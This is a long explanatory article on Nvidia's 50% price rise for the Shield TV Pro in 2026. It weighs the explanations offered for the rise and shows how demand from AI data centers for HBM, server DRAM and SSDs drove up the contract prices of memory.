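# Nvidia's 50% price rise for the Shield TV Pro and the AI memory shortage

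## The price rise and the device

The Shield TV Pro is a small box that connects to a television and plays video, music and games from the internet. Nvidia, the American chip company now best known for the processors in AI data centers, has sold the current version since October 2019. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia raised its US price by 50%, from $199.99 to $299.99, without changing the hardware. It also discontinued the base Shield TV, the cheaper of its two streaming boxes, which had cost $149.99.

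Electronics usually get cheaper as they age, but Nvidia raised the price of the seven-year-old Shield TV Pro by 50%. News outlets covered the rise in English, German, French, Czech and Russian. Nvidia attributed it to the cost of components, including memory. Many reporters attributed that cost to AI data centers, which use very large quantities of memory. There is disagreement over whether the small amount of memory in the box can account for the full $100 increase.

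### From empty shelves to a new price

The base Shield TV became hard to buy before the Pro's price rose. Amazon had not stocked it consistently since early April 2026, according to Android Authority's *The base NVIDIA Shield TV may have quietly reached the end* (July 8, 2026), which cited the streaming-device site AFTVnews. According to 9to5Google's *Nvidia Shield TV (2019) appears to have been quietly discontinued, maybe*, B&H Photo labeled it "discontinued", Best Buy labeled it "inactive", and Nvidia had stopped selling it on its own site. The seven retailers listed on Nvidia's site either had none or offered only used units and units from third-party sellers. Amazon had also cut the price of the separate Shield remote, which had seldom been discounted in six years, and AFTVnews interpreted this as a stock clearance.

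A few months earlier, Nvidia had sounded committed to the line. Andrew Bell, its senior vice president of hardware engineering, told the technology site Ars Technica in early 2026 that the company did not plan to stop production "any time soon", according to BGR's *Nvidia Might Have Quietly Killed One Of The Best Android Streaming Boxes*. Bell also said in the interview, which Notebookcheck covered too, that sales had been stable. Strictly speaking, Nvidia kept to his statement about production, since he was referring to the Shield TV in general and the Pro stayed in production.

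When asked about the empty shelves, Nvidia said the base model was "largely out of stock due to demand" and that it had no news about future availability. Android Authority's *NVIDIA clarifies why you can't find a Shield TV anywhere* (2026) published the statement on July 11. Nvidia did not mention costs in the statement and gave them as a reason only in October. Demand and costs could both have contributed, since a product may sell out due to demand and then stay out of stock because its maker sees no profit in another batch.

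The Pro stayed on sale at the old price through early summer. AisleGopher, a site that tracks retail prices, recorded it at $199.99 at Walmart on June 12, and BGR found it readily available for $199 after the base model disappeared.

The new price became widely known on October 2. Simons (2026), in *Not even the NVIDIA Shield TV Pro is safe*, reported that Amazon was asking $300.26 and Best Buy $299.99, after a Reddit user had spotted the Best Buy listing. Simons had not yet heard from Nvidia and guessed that memory and storage costs were the reason. Within the day, Nvidia confirmed in a statement to the hardware site Wccftech and other outlets that the Pro now cost $299 and that the base model was permanently discontinued.

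TechRadar's *The Nvidia Shield has been discontinued at last*, also of October 2, quotes Nvidia's reason: "the cost of components, including memory, has increased substantially across the industry". In that sentence, Nvidia names memory but not AI, and gives no figure for the Shield itself. The reporters made the link to AI. TechRadar introduces the quotation by saying that the reason is AI, and Khullar (2026), in the headline of *7-year-old Nvidia Shield TV Pro gets shocking 50% price hike*, blames an "AI memory shortage". The link may well be right, but it rests on evidence about the memory market, not on Nvidia's quoted statement.

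Reporters disagree about when the price rose. Finn (2026), in *Even Nvidia's Shield TV Pro Couldn't Escape a $100 Price Hike*, thought it had gone up quietly sometime in September. Jin (2026), in *Shield TV — всё*, a Russian report based on a Chinese one, says the new price took effect on October 2. Finn's date is tentative and Jin's is second-hand, so the only firm fact is that two large US retailers were charging about $300 by the early morning of October 2.

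The higher price should let Nvidia build the Pro in larger numbers again after stocks ran low in recent months, according to an Ars Technica report cited in Brecher's *Nvidia Shield TV Pro mit Chip der Nintendo Switch wird 50% teurer*. 9to5Google still found the Pro widely available in July, so any shortage of it must have started later than the base model's.

### Prices in other countries

Jin writes that the new price applies worldwide. Reports from Europe are less uniform.

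In Germany, the lowest offer Brecher found on October 5 was 329 euros, up from 219 euros. This is a 50% rise, the same as in the United States. Both figures are the lowest offers on a price-comparison site, not official list prices. Brecher links to the site's Austrian edition, so they may reflect Austrian shops as well as German ones. For the Czech Republic, Olšan's *Nvidia zdražila sedm let starý hardware o 50 %* gives a price of about 7,850 koruna, or 327 euros, including value-added tax. Olšan names no shop, and the figure may be a conversion of the dollar price.

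Legouge (2026), in *Sept ans après sa sortie, la NVIDIA Shield TV Pro*, reported on October 5 that the French price was still unchanged "for now". Prices in neighboring countries can differ simply because shops in one still have stock bought at the old wholesale price, but Legouge's wording does not establish whether that was the cause here. TechRadar's figures for Britain and Australia, about £225 and AU$429 before tax, are conversions of the US price and do not show what buyers there paid.

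These prices are from the first days of October 2026. Shops may have changed them since, especially with holiday discounts.

### What the box does

A streaming box replaces a smart television's built-in software, and usually runs faster and works for more years. The Shield runs Android TV, Google's operating system for televisions, with apps such as Netflix, YouTube and Prime Video. It plays 4K video, which has four times as many pixels as ordinary high definition, and supports two widely used formats, Dolby Vision for picture and Dolby Atmos for surround sound. It also uses a small AI model on the box to sharpen high-definition video to 4K. It can stream games from remote servers through GeForce Now, Nvidia's cloud gaming service.

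The Shield TV Pro runs on the Tegra X1+, an Nvidia chip that combines general-purpose Arm cores with a graphics unit and is closely related to the chip in the first Nintendo Switch. It has 3 GB of working memory and 16 GB of storage. The base model had the same processor with 2 GB of memory and 8 GB of storage, in a tube 16.5 cm long that could be hidden behind the television. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia unveils a smaller, cheaper, more powerful Shield TV set-top box*, the base model took a microSD card for extra storage at launch, while the Pro had two USB 3.0 ports for external drives and could run a Plex media server, which catalogs a person's own films and streams them to other devices in the house.

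Those extras explain much of the Pro's following. People with large film collections can plug in a hard drive and use the box as a small home server. *NVIDIA Reveals New SHIELD TV* (Shilov, 2019) also lists the ability to send high-quality soundtracks, such as Dolby TrueHD and DTS-HD, to a separate audio receiver without decoding them first. Simons adds that the Pro is one of the few Android TV boxes with a 64-bit version of Android, which suits it to games and emulators (programs that imitate old game consoles). The base model had fewer of these features and competed with newer, cheaper boxes, and 9to5Google judged that it was never the favorite.

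These buyers also value long support. Nvidia's *SHIELD Experience Upgrade 9.2.4* brought the security patches up to January 2026, more than six years after the 2019 boxes went on sale, and Olšan credits the long support for the Shield's standing among enthusiasts. The hardware is dated, however. It supports nothing newer than Wi-Fi 5, and its chip cannot decode AV1, a video format that was rare in 2019 and that Bell named in early 2026 as a priority for any successor.

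The first Shield TV came out in 2015, but the Pro on sale in 2026 is the October 2019 model. Finn and Brecher count from 2019 and call the Shield seven years old, while Simons counts from 2015 and calls it more than ten. The 2019 model has a new version of the earlier chip, which Nvidia rated as up to 25% faster but which has essentially the same features. Olšan describes the model as a light refresh of the older hardware, which is a fair description of the processor. The 2019 date is more useful for considering cost, because Nvidia has to buy the parts used in that design.

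### What earlier models cost

The Pro has cost $299.99 before, but with different hardware. The launch prices and contents below come from Shilov's comparison of the three generations, and the last row adds the October 2026 price.

| Model | US price | Working memory | Storage | Supplied with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, basic | $199.99 | 3 GB | 16 GB flash | game controller |
| 2015, Pro | $299.99 | 3 GB | 16 GB flash, 500 GB hard drive | game controller |
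| 2017, basic | $199.99 | 3 GB | 16 GB flash | game controller, remote |
| 2017, Pro | $299.99 | 3 GB | 16 GB flash, 500 GB hard drive | game controller, remote |
| 2019, base | $149.99 | 2 GB | 8 GB flash | remote |
| 2019, Pro | $199.99 | 3 GB | 16 GB flash | remote |
| 2019, Pro, from October 2026 | $299.99 | 3 GB | 16 GB flash | remote |

When Nvidia cut the Pro's price by $100 in 2019, it also removed the hard drive and the game controller. In 2026 it raised the price by $100 without restoring either. Finn's remark that the Shield TV Pro is now more expensive than ever is therefore true of the 2019 model, but earlier models sold as the Pro cost as much. The 2019 Pro has the same amount of memory and flash storage as the basic boxes of 2015 and 2017, which cost $199.99.

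Nvidia had also made smaller price cuts. PhoneArena's *NVIDIA permanently drops the base price of the Shield TV to $179* describes how, before the 2019 redesign, the company began selling the 16 GB box without its controller to match the price of the Apple TV 4K. The version with the controller stayed at $199 and the 500 GB Pro at $299.

The Pro's price hardly changed between 2019 and the rise. Before the rise, Nvidia's product page listed the two models at their US launch prices of $149.99 and $199.99, and at C$199.99 and C$259.99 in Canada. AisleGopher recorded Walmart prices for the Pro between $174.99 and $199.99 from December 2022 to June 2026, and the average of $199.63 suggests that discounts were few or brief. Some third-party sellers charged as much as $299 in that period, the same as Nvidia's new price.

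### Terms for memory and prices

The box contains two kinds of memory. One is DRAM, the fast working memory that holds whatever the processor is using, such as a running app or the next seconds of a film. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away and needs constant renewal, so it loses its contents when the power goes off. The Pro has 3 GB of it. Phones and small devices use low-power versions of DRAM. Shilov's table lists an older generation of these, LPDDR4, for the 2015 and 2017 boxes, but gives only the memory capacity for the 2019 models.

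NAND flash is slower, but it traps the charge so that it stays for years without power. Devices therefore use it for storage. The Pro's 16 GB hold the operating system, the apps and their data. DRAM and NAND flash are different products with separate prices, so one can be scarce without the other being scarce.

Memory makers sell to large buyers at a contract price, usually negotiated for a quarter at a time, and on the open market at a spot price for immediate delivery. Spot prices change daily, contract prices follow in steps, and the two can differ widely. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #price hike* reports that in an earlier downturn, the spot price of some NAND wafers, the silicon discs that makers cut into chips, fell more than 20% below the contract price. In the first quarter of 2026, DRAM contract prices rose by as much as 98%, according to figures from the market research firm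 TrendForce cited by Consumer Reports. Nvidia has not disclosed what it pays for the Shield's memory or when it bought the chips it now uses, so any estimate of its memory costs has to assume either contract or spot prices.

The amount that a percentage rise in memory prices adds to the cost of making a device also depends on the memory's original price. A doubling adds $10 if the memory cost $10, and $40 if it cost $40.

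A product's bill of materials is the total cost of the parts in one unit. For the Shield, these include the processor, memory, circuit board, power supply, case and remote. The total excludes assembly, shipping, software work and the retailer's share, so it is always well below the price of a device that sells at a profit. Nvidia does not publish a bill of materials for the Shield.

Pass-through is the change in a product's price divided by the change in the cost of making it. If the Pro had become $100 more expensive to make, the pass-through of its $100 price rise would be 1, and Nvidia and the shops together would earn the same number of dollars per box as before. If the cost had gone up by $25, the pass-through would be 4. Many firms set prices as a multiple of cost, so a pass-through above 1 does not by itself show that a company is using a shortage as a pretext. For example, a maker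 that always charges twice what its parts cost will raise its price by $100 when those parts cost $50 more.

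## Explanations offered for the rise

Nvidia and most reporters attribute the $100 increase to higher component costs. Some writers add that the Shield needs older kinds of memory, which are becoming hard to buy. Jan Olšan of the Czech technology site Cnews doubts that costs explain the whole increase and suspects that Nvidia has other reasons for charging more. Carrie Marshall of TechRadar points out that Nvidia itself sells the AI chips that reporters blame for the shortage.

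### Higher component costs

Nvidia says parts cost substantially more. If so, it had to raise the price of each Shield model, accept a smaller profit on it, or stop making it. Nvidia raised the price of the Pro and stopped making the base model.

Simons reasoned that Nvidia would have to pass its higher costs on to buyers to keep the same profit margin. Brecher writes that such increases have become common because DRAM and NAND flash have made electronics far more expensive to produce over the past year.

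The best evidence for this explanation is that other companies raised their prices too. Finn reports that Apple, Amazon, Roku and Google all increased the prices of their streaming players in the months before Nvidia did. He attributes all of these increases to rising component costs, including memory, and says many of the most expensive players went up by $50 to $100. These companies run very different businesses, so they are unlikely to have all lost interest in their streaming boxes in the same year.

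The pattern is weaker evidence about the size of any one increase. When Google raised the price of its unchanged Google TV Streamer from $99.99 to $149.99, it gave no reason, and Droid Life could only assume that memory and chip shortages were the cause. A company can also raise its price more easily once its rivals have raised theirs, regardless of its own costs.

Brecher reports that the higher price should let Nvidia build the Pro in larger numbers again, which also fits the cost explanation. If memory becomes more expensive while the Pro stays at $199.99, Nvidia earns less on each unit and eventually has no reason to order more. At $299.99, it could pay current memory prices and still make a profit. This would explain both the low stocks of recent months and the new price. Brecher's claim is a forecast and includes no production figures, so it is not evidence that Nvidia has already built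 more.

Higher costs could also explain why Nvidia kept only the Pro. The base model had two-thirds of the Pro's working memory and half its storage. If memory added $100 to the cost of a Pro, it would have added $50 to $67 to the cost of a base model, and Nvidia would have had to charge roughly $200 to $217 to pass that on. 9to5Google already thought the base model was hard to sell at $149 in July, when the Google TV Streamer cost $99 and Walmart's Onn 4K Pro cost $59. Both had newer hardware. BGR speculated at the time that Nvidia might drop the base model to make the Pro easier to sustain. Android Authority also mentioned rising memory costs, but offered the simpler explanation that Nvidia may have wanted a shorter product list and cut the model that fewer people bought.

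According to Jin, Nvidia linked the cost of memory to AI, because manufacturers are moving factory capacity to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside AI chips. This explanation is not in Nvidia's quoted statement, so Jin or the Chinese report behind the article may have added it as background.

Jin also mentions the Shield's 50% increase alongside a Morgan Stanley forecast that the price of DDR4, an older type of DRAM common in PCs, could rise 50% in the third quarter. The matching percentages are a coincidence. A 50% rise in memory prices would add $100 to the cost of a Pro only if its memory had cost $200, and the whole device sold for $199.99. To add that much, memory prices would have to rise to several times their earlier level.

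### Scarcity of older memory

The price of the Shield's memory may have risen sharply if the box needs a type that manufacturers are abandoning. A device maker can't simply switch to a newer generation of memory, because the circuits that control the memory are built into the processor. A chip designed for LPDDR4 generally cannot use the newer LPDDR5. The first Shield boxes used LPDDR4, and the 2019 models have a closely related processor, so Nvidia almost certainly still needs LPDDR4 or its lower-voltage variant, LPDDR4X. When manufacturers retire a type of memory faster than device makers stop needing it, the remaining buyers compete for a shrinking supply, and even the Shield's 3 GB could become much more expensive.

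In July, before the Pro's price rose, Android Authority wrote that memory makers were giving priority to AI servers, which made it hard to keep consumer electronics in stores, particularly those with older components. The article presented this as speculation about the base model.

Stronger evidence comes from Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers that other companies build into robots, cameras and industrial machines. Connect Tech, which makes products around these modules, reported in a customer notice, *PCN #: CTIU-00115 / CTIU-00116*, that Nvidia was ending four Jetson families early. It said Nvidia had indicated that supply and pricing for modules with LPDDR4 memory had become "increasingly constrained". Connect Tech's *CTI Product EOL Notice* (2026), dated April 30, also names the Jetson Nano, which uses a version of the Shield's Tegra X1 processor.

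Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA Discontinues Older Jetson Modules With LPDDR4 Memory* that customers could not cancel or return new orders, had to place their last ones by July 1, 2026, and would receive the final shipments by July 15, 2027. Nvidia had planned to sell most of these modules for longer. In 2024, NVIDIA's *Jetson Product Lifecycle* listed the 8 GB Xavier NX as available until January 2028, the TX2 NX until February 2028 and the TX2i until April 2028. Connect Tech's final shipments come six to nine months before those dates. Nvidia had planned to offer the industrial version of the AGX Xavier until July 2031, four years after the final shipments.

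Mujtaba adds that major manufacturers, including Samsung, have ended production of LPDDR4 and LPDDR4X. Others still make them, but demand remains high. CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) lists Nvidia's decision alongside other effects of expensive memory on small computers, such as a quadrupling in the price of some single-board computers since 2024.

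Nvidia buys enormous quantities of memory for its AI products, but its size evidently did not protect it from the shortage of older memory such as the Shield's LPDDR4. In the Jetson notices, it shortened the lives of products that industrial customers had designed into their own machines, even though changing a module can mean redesigning and retesting the whole product. The timing also fits the scarcity argument, since the base Shield had disappeared from regular stock at Amazon a few weeks earlier, in early April.

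The Jetson case is limited evidence about the Shield. The notices concern modules with 4 GB to 32 GB of memory and do not mention the streaming boxes. Connect Tech is relaying Nvidia's reason secondhand. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in ending the old modules, since that encourages customers to move to its newer Orin and Thor modules. The Pro stayed in production, so Nvidia can still obtain some memory for it, at a price it has not disclosed.

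### Nvidia's own pricing

Olšan thinks a $100 increase is too much, even given the scarcity of older types of memory. He points out that the Pro contains little memory and storage, and that its processor is made with an older 16-nanometer process rather than one of the advanced processes that AI chips compete for. He would be surprised if the cost of making such a device had risen that much. He also notes that Nintendo raised the price of the Switch 2, which has several times as much memory, by only $50.

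Nvidia has also raised the price of the DGX Spark, its small desktop computer for AI work, as Olšan mentions. According to an earlier Cnews headline, a version with 64 GB of memory now costs more than the original with 128 GB did. Memory prices are a plausible cause of that increase. They are a less obvious explanation for the Pro's increase, because the Pro has less than a twentieth as much memory as the smaller DGX Spark.

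Olšan tentatively suggests two explanations. Nvidia may no longer care much about selling the Shield, and so may not bother to keep its costs down, for example by negotiating a good contract for the memory. Alternatively, the Pro may soon disappear from sale, and Nvidia may be trying to earn more from the remaining stock before it does.

If Nvidia neglected to negotiate memory prices, its statement about costs would be accurate because it would be paying more for memory, although a more attentive company could have avoided part of the increase. If Nvidia is charging more for its last stock, it could be selling boxes it built earlier with cheaper memory. Current memory prices would then be an excuse, or at most a guide to the cost of building another batch.

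Brecher shares Olšan's surprise at the size of the increase but does not suspect a hidden motive. He also reports larger production, which conflicts with the idea that Nvidia is taking a last profit before abandoning the product. Stocks had run low, leaving few old boxes to sell at the new price, and companies do not usually plan to make more of a product they are about to drop. Both accounts could still be right if Nvidia made one last large purchase of memory, built boxes from it for a year or so, and then stopped. Connect Tech's customers had to do roughly the same with the Jetson modules.

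The main evidence that Nvidia had not lost interest in the Shield is Andrew Bell's comment in early 2026 that the company had no plans to stop making it soon. Notebookcheck connects this with the stable sales. Outlets differ on what Bell ruled out. Android Authority's version covers both production and updates, while Engadget's *NVIDIA updates Shield TV after pledging further support* mentions only support, which can continue for years after production ends. Engadget also quotes Bell saying that Nvidia had "played with new concepts", and reports that a new model would probably support newer video formats.

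Bell's comments make it less likely that Nvidia is indifferent to the Shield, but they do not settle why the price rose. He did not discuss the price, and he was speaking before Nvidia ended the base model. 9to5Google remarked in July that plans could easily have changed in the months since he spoke. Even if Nvidia is interested in a successor, it could still be seeking a last profit from the current box, as Olšan suggests, because a company that intends to replace a seven-year-old product has little reason to keep it cheap.

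Ordinary percentage margins could explain why the price rose by more than costs, without either of the motives Olšan suggests. If Nvidia and the shops kept their usual margins, a cost increase of well under $100, which would be consistent with Olšan's claim, could have raised the retail price by $100.

### Nvidia's part in the shortage

TechRadar reports Nvidia's explanation sarcastically. Marshall writes "If only Nvidia knew who was responsible" for the high prices, mocking the company for blaming the cost of memory while it sells the memory-heavy AI chips used in data centers.

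Marshall accepts that higher costs caused the price rise, but her complaint is about Nvidia's responsibility for those costs. If demand for AI hardware made memory scarce, Nvidia's statement about its costs is true, and the company also helped raise them. Even so, it has to pay the market price for the memory in a Shield, like other customers.

Nvidia is a very large contributor to the memory shortage, but its share of the responsibility is hard to determine because other companies contribute too. Nvidia designs and sells the chips, while cloud and AI companies decide how many data centers to build and memory makers decide which kinds of memory to produce. Rival AI chips also need large amounts of memory.

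Simons remarks that Nvidia can hardly be worried about profits when AI is bringing in so much money elsewhere, which raises the question of whether it should have absorbed the cost. Nvidia does not publish sales figures for the Shield, but if it sold 100,000 boxes a year, giving up $100 on each would cost it $10 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size. But companies do not normally run a product at a loss just because another division is rich, and a product that depends on such a subsidy is easy to cancel. Simons's remark shows that Nvidia had a choice, but not that its costs rose by less than it implied.

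The AI boom could also have affected the Shield without a memory shortage. Android Authority suggested in July that the cheaper box might no longer make financial sense for a company so focused on AI. Engineers and purchasing managers who work on the Shield could instead be working on products that earn far more. That would support Olšan's idea of neglect, but AI would still be the underlying cause.

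### Which explanations can be true together

Scarcity of older memory can raise component costs, so it strengthens Nvidia's explanation. Nvidia's part in the shortage is compatible with every account of the price. Olšan's doubts are compatible with a real cost increase of less than $100, and he does not deny that memory has become more expensive.

Two disagreements remain. If higher costs account for the full $100, Olšan's suspicion about the size of the increase is wrong. And if Nvidia raised the price in order to keep building the Pro for years, it was not simply collecting a last profit from a product it meant to drop. Several questions of fact bear on these disagreements and on the link to AI:

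1. Did AI data centers make memory scarce, or did memory makers' own decisions matter as much? The answer affects how much responsibility Nvidia bears, but not whether its costs rose.
2. Have LPDDR4 and small flash chips risen in price as much as newer memory, or more? Without a steep rise in these older parts, the Shield's small amount of memory could not have added much to its cost.
3. How many dollars could 3 GB of memory and 16 GB of storage have added to the cost of one Pro? A figure near $100 would support Nvidia's explanation in full. A figure of $20 or $30 would leave most of the increase to other parts, to normal percentage margins or to a decision to charge more.
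4. Did devices with more memory rise in price by more dollars? If they rose by less than the Pro, either older parts have become unusually expensive or Nvidia has added something for itself.
5. Will Nvidia keep the Pro in stock at $299.99? A steady supply through 2027 would count against a sale of the last boxes, while a quick disappearance would support it.
6. Will the price come down when memory becomes cheaper? A cut would suggest that costs had driven the increase. A price that stayed at $299.99 would be harder to interpret, because companies are often slow to lower prices even when the original increase was justified.

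## How AI data centers made memory scarce

Streaming boxes and AI servers get their DRAM from the same small group of manufacturers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron earned 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Their factories can process a limited number of silicon wafers a month, and a new factory takes years to build. Cloud companies run large data centers and rent out computing power. When they order far more memory for AI, the manufacturers use more of their wafers for server memory, and all other buyers compete for what remains.

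### What AI servers need

An AI server contains several kinds of memory. HBM sits beside the AI chip and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. The server's ordinary processors have their own DRAM, usually on plug-in modules called RDIMMs. Some servers instead use LPDDR5X, a newer generation of the low-power memory in the Shield. Solid-state drives (SSDs) store the AI models and the data they work on in NAND flash.

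At first the boom mostly affected HBM and the largest memory modules. It spread to other memory as companies moved from training models to running them for customers, which is called inference. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) describes cloud companies adding general-purpose servers alongside their AI servers and buying RDIMMs of many sizes. These modules use DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM, which also goes into PCs.

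Running a language model takes a lot of memory because the model keeps intermediate results, called the KV cache, for all the text it has already processed. Without the cache, the model would have to repeat calculations for every new word. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, so it becomes very large for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps and call the model at each one.

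Agents also need more ordinary processors to schedule their work and prepare data, and each extra processor needs its own DRAM. According to TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026), AI servers traditionally had one ordinary processor for every eight AI chips. Newer designs are moving to one for every four, and Nvidia's NVL72, a cabinet-sized system, has one for every two.

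AI data centers have also increased demand for flash. HBM is too expensive to hold everything an AI service needs, and hard disks are too slow, so data centers also use SSDs. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects data center demand for SSDs, measured in bits, to grow by more than 80% in 2026.

### How HBM uses up wafers

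HBM takes more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM. Saleem writes in *You Can Blame LPDDR5X For Smartphone Price Increases In 2026* that an HBM chip is 35% to 45% larger than a comparable DRAM chip. If the two chips hold the same amount of data and the HBM chip is 40% larger, a wafer of HBM yields about 71% as many gigabytes as a wafer of ordinary DRAM.

The real loss is greater, because makers stack many HBM chips together and one bad layer can ruin the stack. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E, the generation then entering production, needed about three times as much wafer as DDR5 for the same number of bits. At that ratio, each gigabyte of HBM uses wafer that could have made about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

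HBM3E and DDR5 compete for the same production capacity, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). In May 2024, TrendForce expected HBM3E to take 35% of the three large makers' most advanced wafer production by the end of that year.

### Production follows profit

In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E still cost more than four times as much as DDR5, which gave makers a strong reason to favor it. That advantage did not last, because makers usually fix HBM prices for a year, while the price of ordinary DRAM changes each quarter. In October 2025, TrendForce predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E from early 2026. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026, TrendForce had found that HBM earned less than some server modules.

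Much of the production capacity that consumer memory lost in 2026 went to ordinary server DRAM, so the common explanation that HBM crowded out other memory is incomplete. Moving wafers from HBM back to DDR5 did not help buyers of consumer memory, because the DDR5 went to data centers too.

Cloud companies can outbid most other customers. A server full of expensive AI chips earns nothing until it has memory, so its owner will pay a great deal for it. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) reports that cloud companies accepted price increases more readily than other customers, who then had to accept them too to secure a share of the supply. A company that makes a $200 box is less able to accept such increases, but it cannot sell the box without memory.

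The shortage also affected memory for televisions and streaming boxes. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) describes demand for consumer DRAM in televisions and set-top boxes as weak, but still predicts higher contract prices. The largest makers were cutting production, and smaller Taiwanese companies could not fully replace the lost supply.

AI also raises demand for consumer DRAM through SSDs, many of which contain a small amount of it to keep track of where data is stored. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, a Taiwanese article on TrendForce's research, that SSD makers were the main source of new demand for consumer DRAM in October. A data center that orders more SSDs can therefore compete with makers of televisions and network equipment for the same chips.

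### Supply agreements and slow factories

Cloud and AI companies have also reserved memory years ahead, increasingly through supply agreements of three to five years (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). In September, Han's supply-chain sources put the share of capacity under such agreements at about 50% for Kioxia, a Japanese flash maker, 60% for Micron, and 70% for Samsung and SK Hynix (Han, 2026, *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity*). Samsung itself said in July that it was moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*).

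A supply agreement makes a shortage worse for buyers without one, even though it doesn't use up any memory. Suppose that makers can produce 100 units and customers want 110. If everyone shares the shortage equally, each customer gets about 91% of its order. If customers with agreements get all 60 units they want, the others get 40 of the 50 they want, or 80%. According to a TrendForce news item in January, most phone and PC brands faced a more severe shortage than this and could secure only 50% to 70% of the memory they had planned to buy for the year.

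Memory makers cannot quickly increase production when prices rise. A new factory needs a cleanroom, which is a very large hall with almost no dust, and the machines then take months to install and adjust. TrendForce expected makers to increase output in 2026 mainly by upgrading to processes that fit more bits on each wafer. According to Android Authority, SK Hynix's new M15X factory starts in 2026 and Micron's factories in Idaho start in the second half of 2027.

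Micron also sought to add capacity more quickly than by building a factory. In January 2026 it signed a letter of intent to buy an existing one from the Taiwanese company PSMC for $1.8 billion. The price did not include production equipment, and TrendForce did not expect the purchase to increase supply until 2027.

### Contract prices from late 2025 to late 2026

Memory contract prices were falling at the start of 2025, but by the end of the year they were rising faster than in any earlier boom. Past quarterly increases in DRAM prices peaked at around 35%, according to TrendForce figures published by I-Connect007.

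The table shows how much prices changed from one quarter to the next. "Conventional DRAM" excludes HBM. All figures come from TrendForce's quarterly reviews and from its forecasts, such as *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) and *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026).

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
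| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | about +35% for data center SSDs, over Q3 and Q4 together | results |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | +55–60% | DRAM result, NAND forecast |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | +70–75% | forecasts |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | +10–15% | forecasts |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | +15–20% | forecasts |

These increases compound. By the third quarter of 2026, conventional DRAM cost between 5.0 and 5.7 times as much as a year earlier. If the fourth-quarter forecast is right, the multiple will reach 5.5 to 6.6. NAND flash prices roughly tripled between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

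Several of the figures are forecasts, and TrendForce's forecasts were too low early in the boom. For the fourth quarter of 2025, it first expected DRAM prices to rise 8–13%, then 18–23%, and finally reported a rise of 45–50%. TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of 55–60% for the following quarter, but prices rose 93–98%.

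The later forecasts have been more accurate. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports that DRAM revenue rose 59.5% in the second quarter of 2026 while makers shipped only slightly more memory. This is close to the forecast price rise of 58–63%. In July, Li's *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (2026) reported that suppliers had been signaling price increases of around 30% for the third quarter. In October, TrendForce still estimated the third-quarter DRAM increase at 13–18%.

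*Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026), from the market research firm Counterpoint Research, reports that NAND flash revenue in the third quarter was about five times its level a year earlier, while shipments grew by only 14%. The average price per bit must therefore have risen to about 4.4 times its earlier level. That is more than the tripling in TrendForce's figures, partly because Choi's period starts a quarter earlier and partly because makers sold more expensive data center SSDs.

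The forecast of a 15–20% rise in NAND prices in the fourth quarter now looks too high. By early November, suppliers were saying that prices could rise no further (Han, 2026, *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*). On December 2, TrendForce expected only a slight rise in the average selling price (IT之家, 2026, *TrendForce数据：五大上市NAND闪存制造商2026Q3相关营收环比增长25.2%*). TrendForce has kept its DRAM forecast at 10–15%.

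Most of the increase in DRAM prices came well before Nvidia raised the Pro's price. By the second quarter of 2026, when the base Shield was disappearing from shops, DRAM already cost 4.4 to 4.8 times as much as in the third quarter of 2025. A delay of a few months is plausible if Nvidia was still using memory it had bought at lower prices, or selling boxes built with that memory. However, the table covers broad categories, and prices for the older, smaller chips in a Shield can move differently.

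### How much of the world's memory goes to AI

Analysts have published several estimates of AI's weight in the memory market, many of them close to one half. They measure different things.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND flash will make up 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending (investment in lasting assets such as buildings and servers) in 2026. The figure is memory's share of that spending, not the share of the world's memory that these companies buy.

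Higher prices alone can raise this percentage. For example, if a cloud company spends $100 million, including $20 million on memory, and memory prices quadruple, the same purchases will cost $160 million, including $80 million for memory. Memory's share of spending will rise from 20% to 50%, even though the company buys no more chips. The 47% is therefore better evidence of how expensive memory has become than of how much of it AI uses.

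A second TrendForce estimate, closer to a measure of physical supply, is that HBM and RDIMMs together will take 51% of all DRAM bits in 2026. This overstates AI's share in one way, because some RDIMMs go into servers that do little or no AI work. But it also understates that share, because it leaves out the LPDDR5X in AI servers and counts bits rather than wafers. HBM needs more silicon per bit, so HBM and RDIMMs must take more than 51% of the wafers.

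The market research company IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, Android Authority reported in December 2026 in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. This is the most relevant figure for a company like Nvidia when it buys parts for a streaming box, because it indicates how much memory other customers can still compete for. It doesn't measure AI demand alone, since PC and phone makers can sign supply agreements too.

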